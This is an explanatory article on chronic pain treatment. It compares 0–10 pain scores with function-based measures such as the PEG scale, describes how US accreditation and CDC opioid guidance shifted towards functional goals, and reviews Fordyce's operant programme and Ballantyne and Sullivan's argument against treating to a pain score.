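# Treating chronic pain by function instead of pain scores

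## Pain intensity, interference and function

Chronic pain is pain that lasts or recurs for more than three months. It can follow an injury, an operation or an illness, and sometimes nobody finds a cause. About one in five American adults had chronic pain in 2019, according to the *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About one in fourteen had "high-impact" chronic pain, meaning pain on most days or every day for three months that limited their life or work.

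For decades clinicians judged pain treatment mainly by asking patients to rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). Many now ask what the patient can do. The two measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose a warehouse worker with a bad back rates his pain 7 in January and 7 again in June, but by June he is back at work three days a week. Judged by the rating alone, his treatment has failed. It would count as a success if his rating had fallen to 4 because he had given up work and spent the day in a chair.

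### What each word covers

Pain intensity is how strong the pain is. A woman with an arthritic knee might rate hers 6 out of 10 on the stairs. Pain interference is how much she says the pain disrupts her activities, mood, sleep or enjoyment, for instance by waking her most nights. Function is what she can do or does in daily life, such as carrying her shopping up two flights of stairs.

People often mistake interference for function. An interference question is about the effect of pain ("how much has pain got in the way of...?"), so the answer combines what the patient does with what she thinks is stopping her. If she has a weak heart and stops on the first landing to catch her breath, her function is poor, but her pain interference may be slight. If she gave up dancing ten years ago and no longer misses it, she may report no interference with dancing.

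There are also several ways to measure function. A patient can report it herself, by ticking a box that says she can walk a mile. An observer can test it, by measuring how far she walks in six minutes. Or someone can record what she does in ordinary life: a nurse notes whether she gets out of bed, or a watch counts her steps. These measures may disagree, because a test shows what she can manage on one day with somebody watching, while a step count shows what she does when nobody is. A low step count may be due to bad weather rather than pain. Sean Mackey, who heads pain medicine at Stanford, expects wearable devices to improve quickly. At a workshop on chronic pain and disability, recorded in the National Academies' *Emerging Research on New or Improved Methods* (2025), he suggested that they might give disability assessors real-world evidence of how pain limits people.

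### Describing a patient and setting a target

A clinician can use any of these scores to describe a patient or as a target for treatment. If a patient reports a 7 and the score is only a description, the clinician learns that she has had a bad week and asks why, but the score doesn't automatically trigger any action. With a target, such as a score below 4 or a 30% reduction, the clinician keeps adding treatment until the patient reaches it. This gives people a reason to change the score, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with the patient's health. Staff can ask at a better time of day or sedate the patient, or the patient can do less.

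The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals and other care organisations, has long set standards for how they handle pain. In *Joint Commission changes its pain standards*, Relias Media advises clinicians to look for the reason when the pain a patient reports repeatedly doesn't match how the patient behaves and functions. Possible reasons include stoicism, learned coping skills, and past experience of staff stopping medication as soon as the patient rates the pain lower, which gives the patient good reason to keep reporting a high score.

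Many uses of pain scores fall somewhere between description and target. *Pain preparation for The Joint Commission* (2021), which Massachusetts General Hospital staff used to prepare for an inspection, called for a "comfort/function goal" and a care plan when a score was above the midpoint of the scale. The score prompts a discussion but does not determine its outcome. That seems a sensible use of a measure that Mackey described at a National Academies workshop as overly simplistic and only moderately consistent. Its limited consistency does little harm here, but matters much more when a two-point change decides whether treatment continues.

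The same problems can arise with function scores as with pain intensity scores. If a function score becomes a target, someone has a reason to influence it.

### How the 0–10 rating became a target

The pain rating became prominent around 2000 in response to concern that hospitals overlooked and undertreated pain. The Joint Commission added pain assessment to its manuals for 2000–2001 and planned to score organisations on it from 2001, according to Relias Media's *Joint Commission sets new pain agenda*. Carol Curtiss, a nurse consultant, told the outlet that staff now had to assess pain in every patient.

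The version for nursing homes shows more clearly how a measure could become a target. According to AAPC's *JCAHO Pain Standards Provide Framework for All Facilities*, homes had to assess the nature and intensity of pain in all residents, record the result, and evaluate how well each intervention and the whole programme relieved pain. These duties don't specify any number, but a home that must record intensity and then show relief will probably use the simplest evidence it has, which is a lower score after treatment.

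In a 2016 rebuttal, carried by Pain News Network in *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards*, the Joint Commission listed as misconceptions the claims that it required treatment until the pain score reached zero and that it required treatment by an algorithm tied to the score. The wording of its standards gives this defense some support, but hospitals may have interpreted them differently. Dowell and colleagues report that US opioid prescribing rose fourfold between 1999 and 2010, and that overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose about as much. The overlap in dates does not establish how much of that rise came from pain scoring. The Commission later rewrote its standards, and Relias Media's *Revised Standards on Pain Assessment and Management Reflect Concerns About Opioid Epidemic* described the rewrite as a response to unintended consequences of a national focus on undertreated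 pain.

### Why acute, cancer and end-of-life pain differ

A pain score is a more natural guide when the pain is new. Many common kinds of acute pain ease within days, so a clinician can treat the pain while it is severe and then stop. Even then, Dowell and colleagues advise clinicians to explain that the goal is to make pain manageable rather than to eliminate it.

Chronic pain may last for years, and treatments generally do little to lower pain scores. In trials lasting from one month to just under six, opioids lowered pain by 0.79 of a point more than placebo on the 0–10 scale. The evidence reviews behind the CDC guideline found no longer placebo-controlled trials. In the National Academies' *Considering Best Practices on Chronic Pain Treatment and Management in Adults* (2025), Julie Fritz, a professor of physical therapy at the University of Utah, cited a review of 301 studies of 56 treatments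 for low back pain. Only about a tenth of the treatments, including exercise, measurably reduced pain intensity. A doctor who must lower a chronic pain patient's score from 7 to 3 therefore has few good options, and it is dangerous to keep raising the opioid dose.

Near the end of life, the purpose of care becomes comfort rather than better function. A dying patient's function will decline whatever anyone does, so a functional goal may be pointless or cruel. The CDC guideline does not cover palliative or end-of-life care, or pain from cancer or sickle cell disease. The palliative-care measure that the Joint Commission (2025) specifies for 2026 also focuses on pain itself, counting the patients who screened positive for pain and received a proper clinical assessment within a day. For the screening, the Joint Commission (2025) has staff record severity as none, mild, moderate or severe.

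These cases are not always clearly distinct from ordinary chronic pain. Dowell and colleagues acknowledge that for some patients with progressive disabling diseases, or with catastrophic injuries such as spinal cord trauma, reducing pain without improving physical function may be the more realistic goal. They also accept comfort as the priority in serious illness when the patient and clinician agree on it.

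### The official turn towards function

The CDC's first opioid guideline, in 2016, already named improved function alongside reduced pain among the outcomes it sought. The first change that hospitals could fail an inspection over came from the Joint Commission, with standards in force from 1 January 2018. The reasoning is in the Joint Commission's *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017), which calls the use of numerical pain scales alone "inadequate". The standards ask hospitals to do two things that bear on function:

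- When planning treatment, staff must involve the patient in setting realistic expectations and measurable goals for the "degree, duration, and reduction of pain". They must also discuss how they will judge progress, for example by relief of pain and by improved physical and psychosocial function.
- When reassessing, staff must evaluate and document the response to treatment and the patient's progress towards the goals, "including functional ability".

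This change is smaller than it first appears. The goals that hospital staff and patients must agree on are still about pain, and function is one of the ways to judge progress. The Commission's examples also come from surgery. After a major abdominal operation, the aim may be to take a breath without excessive pain and, some days later, to sit up in bed or walk to the bathroom. Yet the Commission's only reference for the reassessment rule is a 2015 essay by Ballantyne and Sullivan that questioned pain intensity as the metric for chronic pain.

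The Joint Commission extended the revised standards to outpatient care, small "critical access" hospitals and office surgery from 1 January 2019, according to its *Pain assessment and management standards for ambulatory care*. In its *Pain assessment and management standards for office-based surgeries* (2018), the Commission wrote that chronic pain generally needs a fuller assessment, covering physical and functional impairment.

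The CDC guideline of 2022 goes much further. It is voluntary, and it deals chiefly with opioids, so its demands are most precise at the moment when a doctor considers prescribing one for pain that has lasted more than a month. Dowell and colleagues set out a sequence:

1. Before the first prescription, clinician and patient agree goals for both pain and function, and decide together how they will evaluate functional benefit.
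2. The clinician presents better function as "a primary goal" and explains that it can improve even when pain remains. The patient names activities that matter, such as walking the dog, returning to part-time work or going to family events.
3. Within one to four weeks of starting the drug, and then roughly every three months, they check progress. They can go by the patient's own functional goals or use a tool such as the PEG, a short scale that combines ratings of pain and interference.
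4. If the patient has no meaningful, lasting improvement in pain and function, the clinician works with the patient to reduce the dose, or to stop the drug where possible.

The guideline cites a 30% improvement in both pain and function scores as the threshold for meaningful improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to put function first, because a patient who returns to work with her pain still at 7 has reached the goal she set but doesn't meet the threshold. The PEG also relies on the patient's own rating of interference and doesn't test what she can do. Its result describes her function and also informs a decision about her medication.

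Neither the CDC nor the Joint Commission has since reversed its position. In July 2026 the CDC was still presenting the 2022 guideline to clinicians. The Joint Commission rebuilt its hospital manual for January 2026 and eliminated about 48% of the requirements, according to a webinar transcript, the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025). Staff reviewed each requirement that went beyond federal rules and decided whether to keep, move or delete it. The pain rules remain, now as part of Goal 6 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). The wording on measurable goals and functional ability is almost unchanged, and hospitals must document both. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for surgical managers, noted that the new chapter introduced no new requirements. The 2026 text therefore renews the 2018 position and is not a new shift towards function.

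In its *Pearl of the week*, the American Medical Association (AMA) advises doctors to ask patients which activity they can no longer do and what they want to get back to. The AMA still holds that pain scores matter.

Functional goals usually come with multimodal care, which combines physical, psychological and medical treatments. (In surgery, "multimodal" often means only a combination of drugs.) The Joint Commission's *Pain Management*, a brief on the 2026 goal, stresses multimodal strategies, and hospitals must offer some treatment other than drugs. Acceptance and commitment therapy, a psychological method, shows why functional goals and multimodal care go together. As the psychologist Carol Greco explained at the National Academies workshop, patients work towards things they value and become willing to take part in activities while still in pain. A pain score could easily fail to show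 what such a treatment achieves.

### Three positions and what divides them

Supporters of function as the main goal consider treatment successful when patients get back to doing what matters to them, even if their pain rating hardly changes. Others would keep pain relief as the goal, because patients come for treatment because they hurt, and a patient who does more but hurts as much as before still needs treatment. A third group wants to use several measures together and let the patient decide which matters most.

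Their disagreement comes down to three questions:

- Can anyone measure function separately from pain, when so many function scores are the patient's own account of what pain prevents?
- Do function goals resist gaming better than pain scores did, once money, medication or benefits depend on them?
- Do patients whose clinicians aim at function end up better off?

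## The PEG scale and other measures of function

The CDC guideline suggests the three-question PEG to clinicians as a way to check progress. The patient rates, from 0 to 10, her average pain over the past week, how much pain has interfered with her enjoyment of life, and how much it has interfered with her general activity. Her PEG score is the mean of the three ratings, and a higher score is worse.

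### Cutting eleven questions to three

The PEG is a shortened Brief Pain Inventory (BPI). Four of the BPI's questions ask about the severity of pain now and at its worst, least and average over the past week. Another seven ask how much pain interferes with general activity, mood, walking, normal work, relations with other people, sleep and enjoyment of life. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians, a clinician and patient need about five minutes to complete the BPI. That is too long for most primary care practices. *Targeting Chronic Pain in Primary Care Settings Using Behavioral Health Consultants* (Goodie, Kanzler and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.3 minutes for a primary care doctor's entire discussion of chronic pain treatment.

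*Development and Initial Validation of the PEG*, published by Krebs, Lorenz and colleagues in 2009, describes a scale designed for busy clinics. The team developed it on 500 primary care patients in Indianapolis with persistent back, hip or knee pain, half of whom also had depression. They then checked it on 646 veterans attending clinics in California. The veterans, 95% of whom were men, were a more mixed group, and only 61% had any pain when they enrolled.

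The team chose the questions by discussion, guided by statistics. They had decided in advance to keep at least one question each on pain intensity, physical function and emotional function, and they wanted questions that any patient could answer.

- For intensity they took average pain. Too many patients gave answers near the top of the scale for worst pain and near the bottom for least pain. "Pain now" would have missed pain that comes and goes, and clinics were already collecting it.
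- For physical function they took general activity. Interference with work depends on whether the patient has a job, and interference with walking means little to someone in a wheelchair or with a painful shoulder.
- For emotional function they took enjoyment of life. Answers about mood were more closely tied to depression, and in the team's experience patients found the question about relations with other people harder to answer.

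The PEG's developers also tried versions that asked about mood or sleep instead of enjoyment, and one with four questions. The results were much the same, and the fourth question added little.

### Reliability and agreement with other scales

Reliability here means internal consistency, or how far patients who give a high answer to one question also give high answers to the others. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together. It was 0.73 in Indianapolis and 0.89 among the veterans. The veterans' figure is probably higher partly because a large minority of them had no pain and would tend to answer close to 0 on all three questions.

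The pain question does not add to the scale's internal consistency, since alpha in the Indianapolis sample would have been 0.74 without it. The team included the question because they wanted the scale to cover pain, although a single statistical factor accounted for most of the variation in the three answers in both samples.

Krebs and colleagues then compared PEG scores with other measures. The correlation with the full BPI interference scale was 0.89 in Indianapolis and 0.95 among the veterans, and with the BPI severity scale it was 0.69 and 0.84. These correlations are inflated because the PEG's three questions come from the BPI, two from the seven on the interference scale and one from the four on the severity scale.

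Correlations with outside measures were lower. In Indianapolis the PEG correlated 0.60 with the Roland questionnaire, a checklist of disability due to pain, compared with 0.70 for the full BPI interference scale and 0.41 for BPI severity. Including a pain question seems to make the PEG track disability slightly less closely than the interference scale does, though part of the gap may come from asking fewer questions. Among the veterans, the PEG correlated 0.54 with a general index of whether people could manage four activities unaided. A PEG score therefore gives a fair indication of how disabled a patient is, but two patients with the same score may differ a good deal in what they can do.

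### Change over six months

The Indianapolis study followed 210 patients, all from the half of the sample with depression, for six months. Each patient then said whether their pain was better, about the same or worse than at the start.

| Patient's own rating of their pain | Number | PEG at start | PEG at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 66 | 6.35 | 3.37 |
| About the same | 83 | 6.95 | 6.49 |
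| Worse | 61 | 6.99 | 7.10 |

Patients who felt better improved by 3.0 points on average, a large change that the PEG detected about as clearly as the full BPI. But the scores did not separate patients who felt worse from those who felt the same. Krebs and colleagues got the same result when they defined worsening by a second questionnaire, the Chronic Pain Grade. They suggest a ceiling effect, since these patients had severe pain to begin with. That may be part of the explanation, but a patient who starts at 7 can still rise to 8 or 9, and the average score of the 61 patients who felt worse moved by only a tenth of a point. A steady PEG score is therefore not proof that a patient is holding steady.

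Another problem with using the PEG to measure function is that the patients rated the change in their pain, not in their function. A man who had returned to gardening but hurt as much as ever would have had to answer "about the same", and a fall in his PEG score would have counted against the scale. The study shows that PEG scores track what patients say about their pain, but provides much less evidence that they track what patients do.

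A later comparison, *Comparative responsiveness of pain outcome measures among primary care patients* (2010), also used that kind of rating as its standard. Among 427 adults with back, hip or knee pain, the PEG detected improvement about as well as the full BPI scales and better than the two pain questions in the SF-36, a general health survey.

### Testing the PEG on adolescents

In *Identification of high-impact chronic pain in adolescents with musculoskeletal pain*, White, King and colleagues (2026) tested the PEG on 263 patients aged 10 to 18 at three specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. Researchers had previously validated it only in adults. The team wanted a cut-off score that would identify high-impact chronic pain. Their main standard was the Functional Disability Inventory, on which young people rate how hard they find 15 everyday activities, and they defined high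 disability as roughly the worst third of the group.

A PEG cutoff of 6 or more, after rounding to a whole number, worked best. It identified 75% of the adolescents with high disability and correctly ruled it out in 76% of the others. However, 36% of those it flagged did not have high disability, so White and colleagues advise a fuller assessment before planning treatment based on the score.

The general activity question alone identified adolescents with high disability almost as well as all three PEG questions together. For a randomly chosen pair of adolescents, one with high disability and one without, the full PEG ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, the activity question 79%, and the pain question 74%.

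The PEG correlated 0.63 with disability and 0.58 with pain intensity. It also correlated 0.49 with depression, even though its developers had chosen the enjoyment question partly to avoid measuring depression. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since pain and depression worsen each other, but a clinician can't assume that a high score is due to pain alone.

Over the following year, the share of the group at or above the cut-off fell from 42.6% to 21.3%. About half of those who began above it had dropped below it within three months, whether or not they had early physical therapy or psychological care. People tend to arrive at a specialist clinic when they are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. A clinic that measures patients on arrival and again three months later will see many PEG scores fall, and it needs a comparison group to tell whether its treatment caused the improvement.

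The study has other limits. Nobody asked adolescents whether the questions covered what mattered to them, and the disability inventory is itself a self-report.

### A worked score

Suppose a patient rates her average pain 7, interference with enjoyment 8 and interference with activity 6. The ratings sum to 21, so her PEG is 7.0. Here are two ways she might improve:

| | Pain | Enjoyment | Activity | PEG | Fall |
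|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | |
| Only interference falls | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 24% |
| Only pain falls | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5.0 | 29% |

If only interference falls, she gets much more out of life but hurts as much as before. If only pain falls, her pain is nearly gone but her life is as restricted as ever. A clinic that records only the total, 5.3 or 5.0, could not tell which had happened.

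Neither outcome counts as a response under a rule that requires a 30% fall. She would need a PEG score of 4.9 or lower, which means ratings that sum to 14 or less. Pain makes up a third of the score, so pain relief alone would be enough only if her pain rating fell to zero. If only interference improved, her two interference ratings would have to fall by half. Yet she would have counted as a responder on interference alone in the first case, where those ratings fell by 36%, and on pain alone in the second, where her pain rating fell by 86%.

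The mean can hide differences between the three PEG answers, so it is better to record all three as well. The American military's Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale has a similar mix of 0–10 questions on pain, activity, sleep and mood. Goodie and colleagues analysed its answers separately to preserve such differences.

### How large a change matters

The 30% rule began with ratings of pain intensity alone. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* (2001) pooled 2,724 people from ten drug trials and related the change in their 0–10 pain ratings to their overall judgement of how they had changed. A reduction of about 30% has since become the accepted threshold for an important difference in pain intensity, according to *An Assessment of Clinically Important Differences on the Worst Pain Severity Item* (Marcus, Lasch and colleagues, 2018). Others have applied the rule to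 the PEG. *The Impact of a Novel Methodological Process for Needling Scars*, a study of needling treatment, counted a 30% fall in the PEG total as clinically meaningful, and the CDC guideline cites 30% for both pain and function scores.

Estimates of the smallest difference that matters made specifically for the PEG are lower than the 30% threshold for a patient with a high starting score. Goodie and colleagues cite 1 to 2 points. The protocol for a trial after back surgery, *The Effectiveness of a Mindfulness-Based Intervention Integrated with Physical Therapy (MIND-PT)*, uses 1.0 point. The score of the patient in the example falls by 1.7 or 2.0 points. Both are more than 1 point but less than 30%, so whether she counts as a success depends on which rule her clinic uses.

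An average like this is also a poor guide to whether one person has changed. Hays and Peipert (2021) argue in *Between-group minimally important change versus individual treatment responders* that thresholds for comparing groups should not be used to judge change in individuals. They recommend statistics such as the reliable change index, which tests whether a person's change is larger than measurement error would produce.

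With the Indianapolis figures, the standard error of a single score (the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability) is roughly 2.2 × √(1 − 0.73), or 1.1 points. A change score contains the error of two measurements, so to be 95% confident that one patient has really changed, a clinician would need a difference of 1.96 × √2 × 1.1, or just over 3 points. This threshold is probably a little too strict, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of a scale whose questions cover different things. Even so, a 1-point fall in a single patient could easily be noise, although an average fall of 1 point across hundreds of patients in a trial could be solid evidence of change.

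The smallest improvement that matters may also depend on the patient's starting score. *Estimating minimal important change* examined another composite, a pain impact score that runs from 8 to 50 and combines intensity, interference and physical function. By one method, the smallest important improvement was 0.5 points for patients who began with mild scores, 4.5 for moderate and 8.5 for severe. These estimates are imprecise (the range for severe scores was 2.4 to 14.5), but they suggest that one fixed number of points will not suit every patient.

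### The PROMIS questionnaires

The US National Institutes of Health developed PROMIS, a family of health questionnaires that anyone may use. It has separate scales for pain interference and physical function.

PROMIS Pain Interference measures how much pain got in the way of activities. Patients answer each question on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The fixed versions have four, six or eight questions, and a computer version picks each question based on the previous answers. Software converts the total to a T-score, on which 50 is the average for the US population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Higher scores mean more interference, so a patient at 60 reports more than about five in six Americans. The protocol for a diagnostic study, *Quantitative Understanding of Advanced Novel Imaging Techniques for Fasciitis and Biosignature Yield*, classifies scores below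 55 as normal, 55 to 60 as mild, 60 to 70 as moderate and anything higher as severe.

In *Estimating minimally important differences for the PROMIS® Pain Interference Scales*, Chen, Kroenke and colleagues (2018) estimated the smallest important difference at 2 to 3 points in two trials of patients with chronic pain and 3.5 to 4.5 points in a third trial, of stroke survivors. The PROMIS scales leave out pain intensity, so their scores, unlike the PEG's, don't combine it with interference. They still depend on the patient's view of what pain is preventing.

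PROMIS Physical Function instead measures how much difficulty the patient has with particular tasks. In the six-question version, each answer runs from 1 ("unable to do") to 5 ("without any difficulty"), and the total again becomes a T-score. A higher score means better function, so a clinic that uses both scales has to remember that improvement raises this score and lowers the other. The questions cover difficulty from any cause, so a weak heart can lower a patient's score even if her pain treatment is working. The scale also omits mood, sleep and enjoyment.

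### The Roland and Oswestry questionnaires

These two come from research on back pain. The Roland questionnaire is a checklist of 24 statements about the effects of pain, such as walking more slowly than usual or staying in bed more. The patient ticks the statements that apply that day, and the score is the number of ticks, from 0 to 24.

The questionnaire takes seconds to score, but it counts every statement equally and doesn't record how severe each limitation is. A man who could walk 100 metres in March and a mile in June may still tick the statement that he walks only short distances, so his progress will not appear in the score. Little in the questionnaire applies to patients with a painful jaw or migraine.

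The Oswestry Disability Index has ten sections, each with six statements in order of severity, scored from 0 to 5, so it captures degrees of disability that the Roland misses. The clinician adds up the points and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum of 50, so 18 points gives 36%. If the patient skips a section, the maximum falls to 45. Nine sections cover things like lifting, sitting, standing, sleep, social life and travel, but the tenth is about pain intensity, so a patient whose pain eases can improve her disability score without doing anything new. The index leaves out mood, and because its statements concern the back and legs, it reveals little about someone with a painful hand.

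### Walking and sit-to-stand tests

A performance test measures how well the patient does a physical task instead of relying on her account. In the six-minute walk, she walks as far as she can along a flat corridor, resting if necessary, and the score is the distance in metres. In the five-times sit-to-stand test, she stands up from a chair and sits back down five times, as fast as she can, and the score is the time in seconds. A variant counts how many times she can stand up in 30 seconds.

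These tests can be done in an ordinary appointment. *Monitoring chronic pain outcomes*, which gives clinicians treatment advice, recommends the PEG and five timed sit-to-stands at each review. The sit-to-stand time gives the clinician at least one number that does not come from the patient's own rating.

It still depends on the patient's effort. Fear of a flare-up, bad lungs or ill-fitting shoes can slow her down, while practice can make her faster on the second attempt without any change in her health. Both tests mainly exercise the legs, so a violinist with chronic shoulder pain could do well on them and still be unable to play.

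The distance or time recorded in a performance test also doesn't show how much the test hurt. A patient who walks the same 400 metres with half the pain has improved, but the recorded distance is the same. Researchers can ask patients to rate their pain during the task, because a 0–10 rating taken while they sit in a waiting room may miss pain on movement. *Minimal Clinically Important Change of Movement Pain in Musculoskeletal Pain Conditions* (2024), which used data from 315 people with fibromyalgia or Achilles tendon pain, treats pain on movement as distinct from pain at rest.

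### Activity monitors

A monitor worn on the wrist, hip or thigh records acceleration many times a second. Software turns the signal into daily steps, minutes of movement above a set intensity, or hours spent lying, sitting and upright. Researchers usually average several days and discard days when the patient wore the device too little. The cut-offs vary between devices and studies, so 6,000 steps on one watch may not equal 6,000 on another.

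An activity monitor records movement during ordinary life at home, but not the purpose of the movement or how hard it was for the patient. A patient who walks three thousand steps around a supermarket gets the same count as one who paces her bedroom for three thousand steps at night because her back hurts too much to lie down. Many wrist and hip devices also undercount cycling, swimming and lifting, and none record whether a patient has gone back to her choir. A patient's weekly step count may even fall as her life becomes easier, for example if she used to overdo it on good days and then spend two days in bed, but has learned to spread her activity out.

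## The case for making function the goal

Some clinicians judged pain treatment by what patients did long before smartwatches could track activity. In the 1960s Wilbert Fordyce, a psychologist at the University of Washington, built a hospital programme on the idea that people with chronic pain can do more even if their pain has not eased. Much of today's multimodal care still uses his methods.

### Fordyce's programme

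In UCLA's *Oral History Interview with Wilbert E. Fordyce* (2001), recorded in 1993, Fordyce described how the approach began. A chemist with rheumatoid arthritis was on his ward to get moving again. The disease was in remission, but the man had spent four days in bed, saying he couldn't bear even his sleeve touching his arm. Fordyce had just heard a lecture on how other people's reactions shape behaviour. He and two colleagues agreed to look out of the window whenever the patient mentioned pain and to turn back when he stopped. They did this for two or three minutes and left. The man got up, dressed and went to his exercises. He never missed another session, although by the next day he had worked out what they were doing. Fordyce called the idea harebrained and said he couldn't claim cause and effect.

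Fordyce's approach was based on operant conditioning, the principle that people do more of what is rewarded and less of what isn't. He applied it to pain behaviour, which is anything a person does that shows pain, such as limping, groaning, resting or asking for pills. A husband who takes over the cooking whenever his wife winces may be unintentionally rewarding her for wincing. She isn't faking, and her pain may have begun with a real injury. But on Fordyce's account, habits like these can keep her disabled long after the injury has healed.

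The Institute of Medicine's *Pain and Disability* (1987) lists the usual parts of such programmes, which were common by then. Staff encouraged exercise, hobbies, social contact and plans for work. They ignored complaints and inactivity, and taught a relative or colleague to do the same.

A patient who gets a painkiller only when she says she hurts has a reason to say so. Fordyce's staff therefore gave each dose at a fixed time, whether or not she complained. They mixed the drug into a syrup, the "pain cocktail", that masked its taste and colour, so they could lower the dose without her noticing. This was deceptive unless she had agreed beforehand to a hidden reduction.

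Fordyce set exercise by quota for much the same reason. A patient who walks until it hurts and then sits down is rewarded with rest for hurting, so under a quota she rests after a set number of laps, which rewards the walking instead. To set the quota, the team first had patients exercise until pain, weakness or fatigue made them want to stop, his former colleague Butler (2017) explains in *The wit and wisdom of Wilbert (Bill) Fordyce*. Patients invariably stopped at a number ending in 5 or 0, which convinced the staff that they hadn't reached their limit. The first quota was 75% of that number, so a patient who managed 20 leg raises would begin with 15 and build up gradually.

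Early patients became much more active. The first, a car dismantler who hadn't worked for two years, went back to heavy physical work. The third had been lying down for 22 or 23 hours a day. When a car journey to her parents became painful, she got out on the hard shoulder, sent her husband 1.1 miles ahead and walked to meet him, because that was the distance she had built up to on the ward.

These were case histories without a control group. A later study of inpatients, in 1973, showed more activity and less medication, according to *foundations from the Foundation*, from the American Psychological Association's rehabilitation division (Division 22). *External contingency management for chronic pain* (1982), a critical review, found the methods promising but the research too weak for firm conclusions. Fordyce himself thought that about a fifth of the people who came to a pain clinic were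 "chronic sufferers", and that even good programmes made a major difference to at most 15 to 20% of that group.

He did not rely on patients to report their own progress, because they knew staff wanted to hear that they were exercising more. Staff went to the gym and watched them instead. Patients also drew graphs of their activity, and Butler recalls that a few tried to make their function look better than it was, even though little more than approval was at stake.

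Complaints of pain are no more reliable in a programme that discourages them. *New Insights into the Pathophysiology and Treatment of Fibromyalgia* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded people with back pain and healthy volunteers for raising or lowering their pain ratings. Both groups learned to do this equally well. A patient on Fordyce's ward might have stopped mentioning her pain even though it was as bad as ever, so the case for his method has to depend on what patients did rather than on what they said about their pain.

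Fordyce also had a maxim that without pain behaviour there is no pain problem. His interviewer, John Liebeskind, objected that someone who works and sleeps normally but hurts a lot surely still has a problem worth treating. Fordyce replied that if nobody can readily fix the pain, and it doesn't affect anything the patient wants to do, then from a clinician's point of view there is no problem. He agreed that pain after an operation was different. His answer applies only to pain that doctors can't readily fix.

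### Functional restoration

In Dallas in the 1980s, Tom Mayer, an orthopaedic surgeon, and Robert Gatchel, a psychologist, took a more physical approach with workers disabled by back pain. They argued that long rest weakens patients' muscles, stiffens their joints and reduces their stamina, until this deconditioning may limit them more than the original injury. Mayer and Gatchel measured how far patients could bend, how strong their trunks were and how much they could lift, and used the results to plan their training. Later tests showed whether patients were getting stronger, regardless of how much pain they reported. The programme also included psychological treatment and preparation for work.

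The method spread well beyond Texas. Caby, Olivier and colleagues (2016) evaluated an intensive French version in *A Controlled and Retrospective Study of 144 Chronic Low Back Pain Patients*. *Effectiveness of three treatment strategies on occupational limitations and quality of life* reports that, for patients on long sick leave, the explicit goal of treatment is increasingly to get them back to work or keep them there, whatever happens to the pain. It describes the results for function and work as encouraging, but cautions that intensive programmes are too expensive to offer to more than a minority of patients.

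Work is easier to verify than a pain rating, because an employer's records don't depend on how the patient feels when he fills in a form. But factors other than health also affect whether a patient works. A man who is fit to lift boxes will stay unemployed if the warehouse has closed, and one who badly needs the money may go back before he is ready.

### Ballantyne and Sullivan's argument

The opioid crisis gave the case for function a new urgency. Jane Ballantyne, an anaesthetist, and Mark Sullivan, a psychiatrist, both at Fordyce's old university, made it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Intensity of Chronic Pain — The Wrong Metric?* (2015). They returned to it in *Must we reduce pain intensity to treat chronic pain?* (2016), and restated it in an essay for the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), *When pain is chronic, is a pain score the right basis for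 opioid treatment?* Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The intensity of chronic pain is a poor guide to tissue damage (empirical).
2. Treating to a score favours whatever lowers the score fastest, which is usually an opioid (empirical).
3. A lower score need not mean a better life (empirical).
4. Being able to live, work and enjoy life matters more than how much it hurts (a value).
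5. Treatment should therefore aim mainly to reduce disability, distress and suffering (conclusion).

Ballantyne and Sullivan cite brain imaging for the first premise. New pain is associated with activity in regions that process sensation, but if it persists, what feels like the same pain is associated with regions involved in emotion and reward. *Pain rewarded*, a protocol for a review of conditioning experiments, goes further, calling chronic non-specific muscle and joint pain unrelated to the extent of tissue damage.

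A doctor can't assume that a patient who reports an 8 has a worse injury than one who reports a 5. But Ballantyne and Sullivan suggest that a high rating may reflect helplessness and hopelessness, and Butler thinks that pain ratings reflect suffering better than they reflect signals from injured tissue. If that's right, a falling score may mean that suffering has eased, which is what they want treatment to achieve. The possible mismatch between score and injury is a good reason not to prescribe a drug for every high score, but a weaker reason to stop asking for the score.

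The second premise draws on the history of cancer care. In the 1980s the World Health Organization encouraged doctors to raise the opioid dose of dying patients until their pain was under control. Ballantyne and Sullivan call this principle "titrate to effect", and they think it worked well at the end of life. With chronic pain, they argue, no other treatment lowers scores fast enough, so doctors who follow the principle end up prescribing opioids. The patients who report the most intense pain often also have mental illness or drug problems. Doctors who treat the score therefore tend to give long-term opioids to the people most likely to be harmed by them, which Ballantyne and Sullivan call "adverse selection".

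Opioids look so good to doctors who watch pain scores partly because a check after two weeks would measure the drugs at their most effective. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a recent review, pooled trials in osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain. Opioids beat the comparison treatments only in short trials, which lasted 2.7 weeks on average. In those trials, doctors had to treat about seven patients for one more to get meaningful relief. In three trials averaging 7.3 weeks, opioids had no clear advantage, and in the longest trials slightly fewer patients got relief on opioids than without them.

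In the SPACE trial, Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 240 American veterans with moderate to severe chronic back pain, or pain from hip or knee osteoarthritis, to a year of treatment with opioids or with other drugs, beginning with paracetamol or anti-inflammatories. The primary outcome was function, measured with the BPI's seven interference questions. After 12 months the average interference score was 3.4 with opioids and 3.3 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Pain intensity was slightly worse with opioids, at 4.0 against 3.5. Patients knew which drugs they were taking, and the trial excluded people already on long-term opioids, so it doesn't show what happens when such patients stop. The result supports Ballantyne and Sullivan's distrust of opioids, but it doesn't show that pain intensity is the wrong goal, because a doctor who compared only pain scores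 after a year would also have chosen the other drugs.

The second premise could therefore support a different conclusion. If score targets push doctors towards opioids, one remedy is to restrict opioids and keep trying to lower pain scores by safer means.

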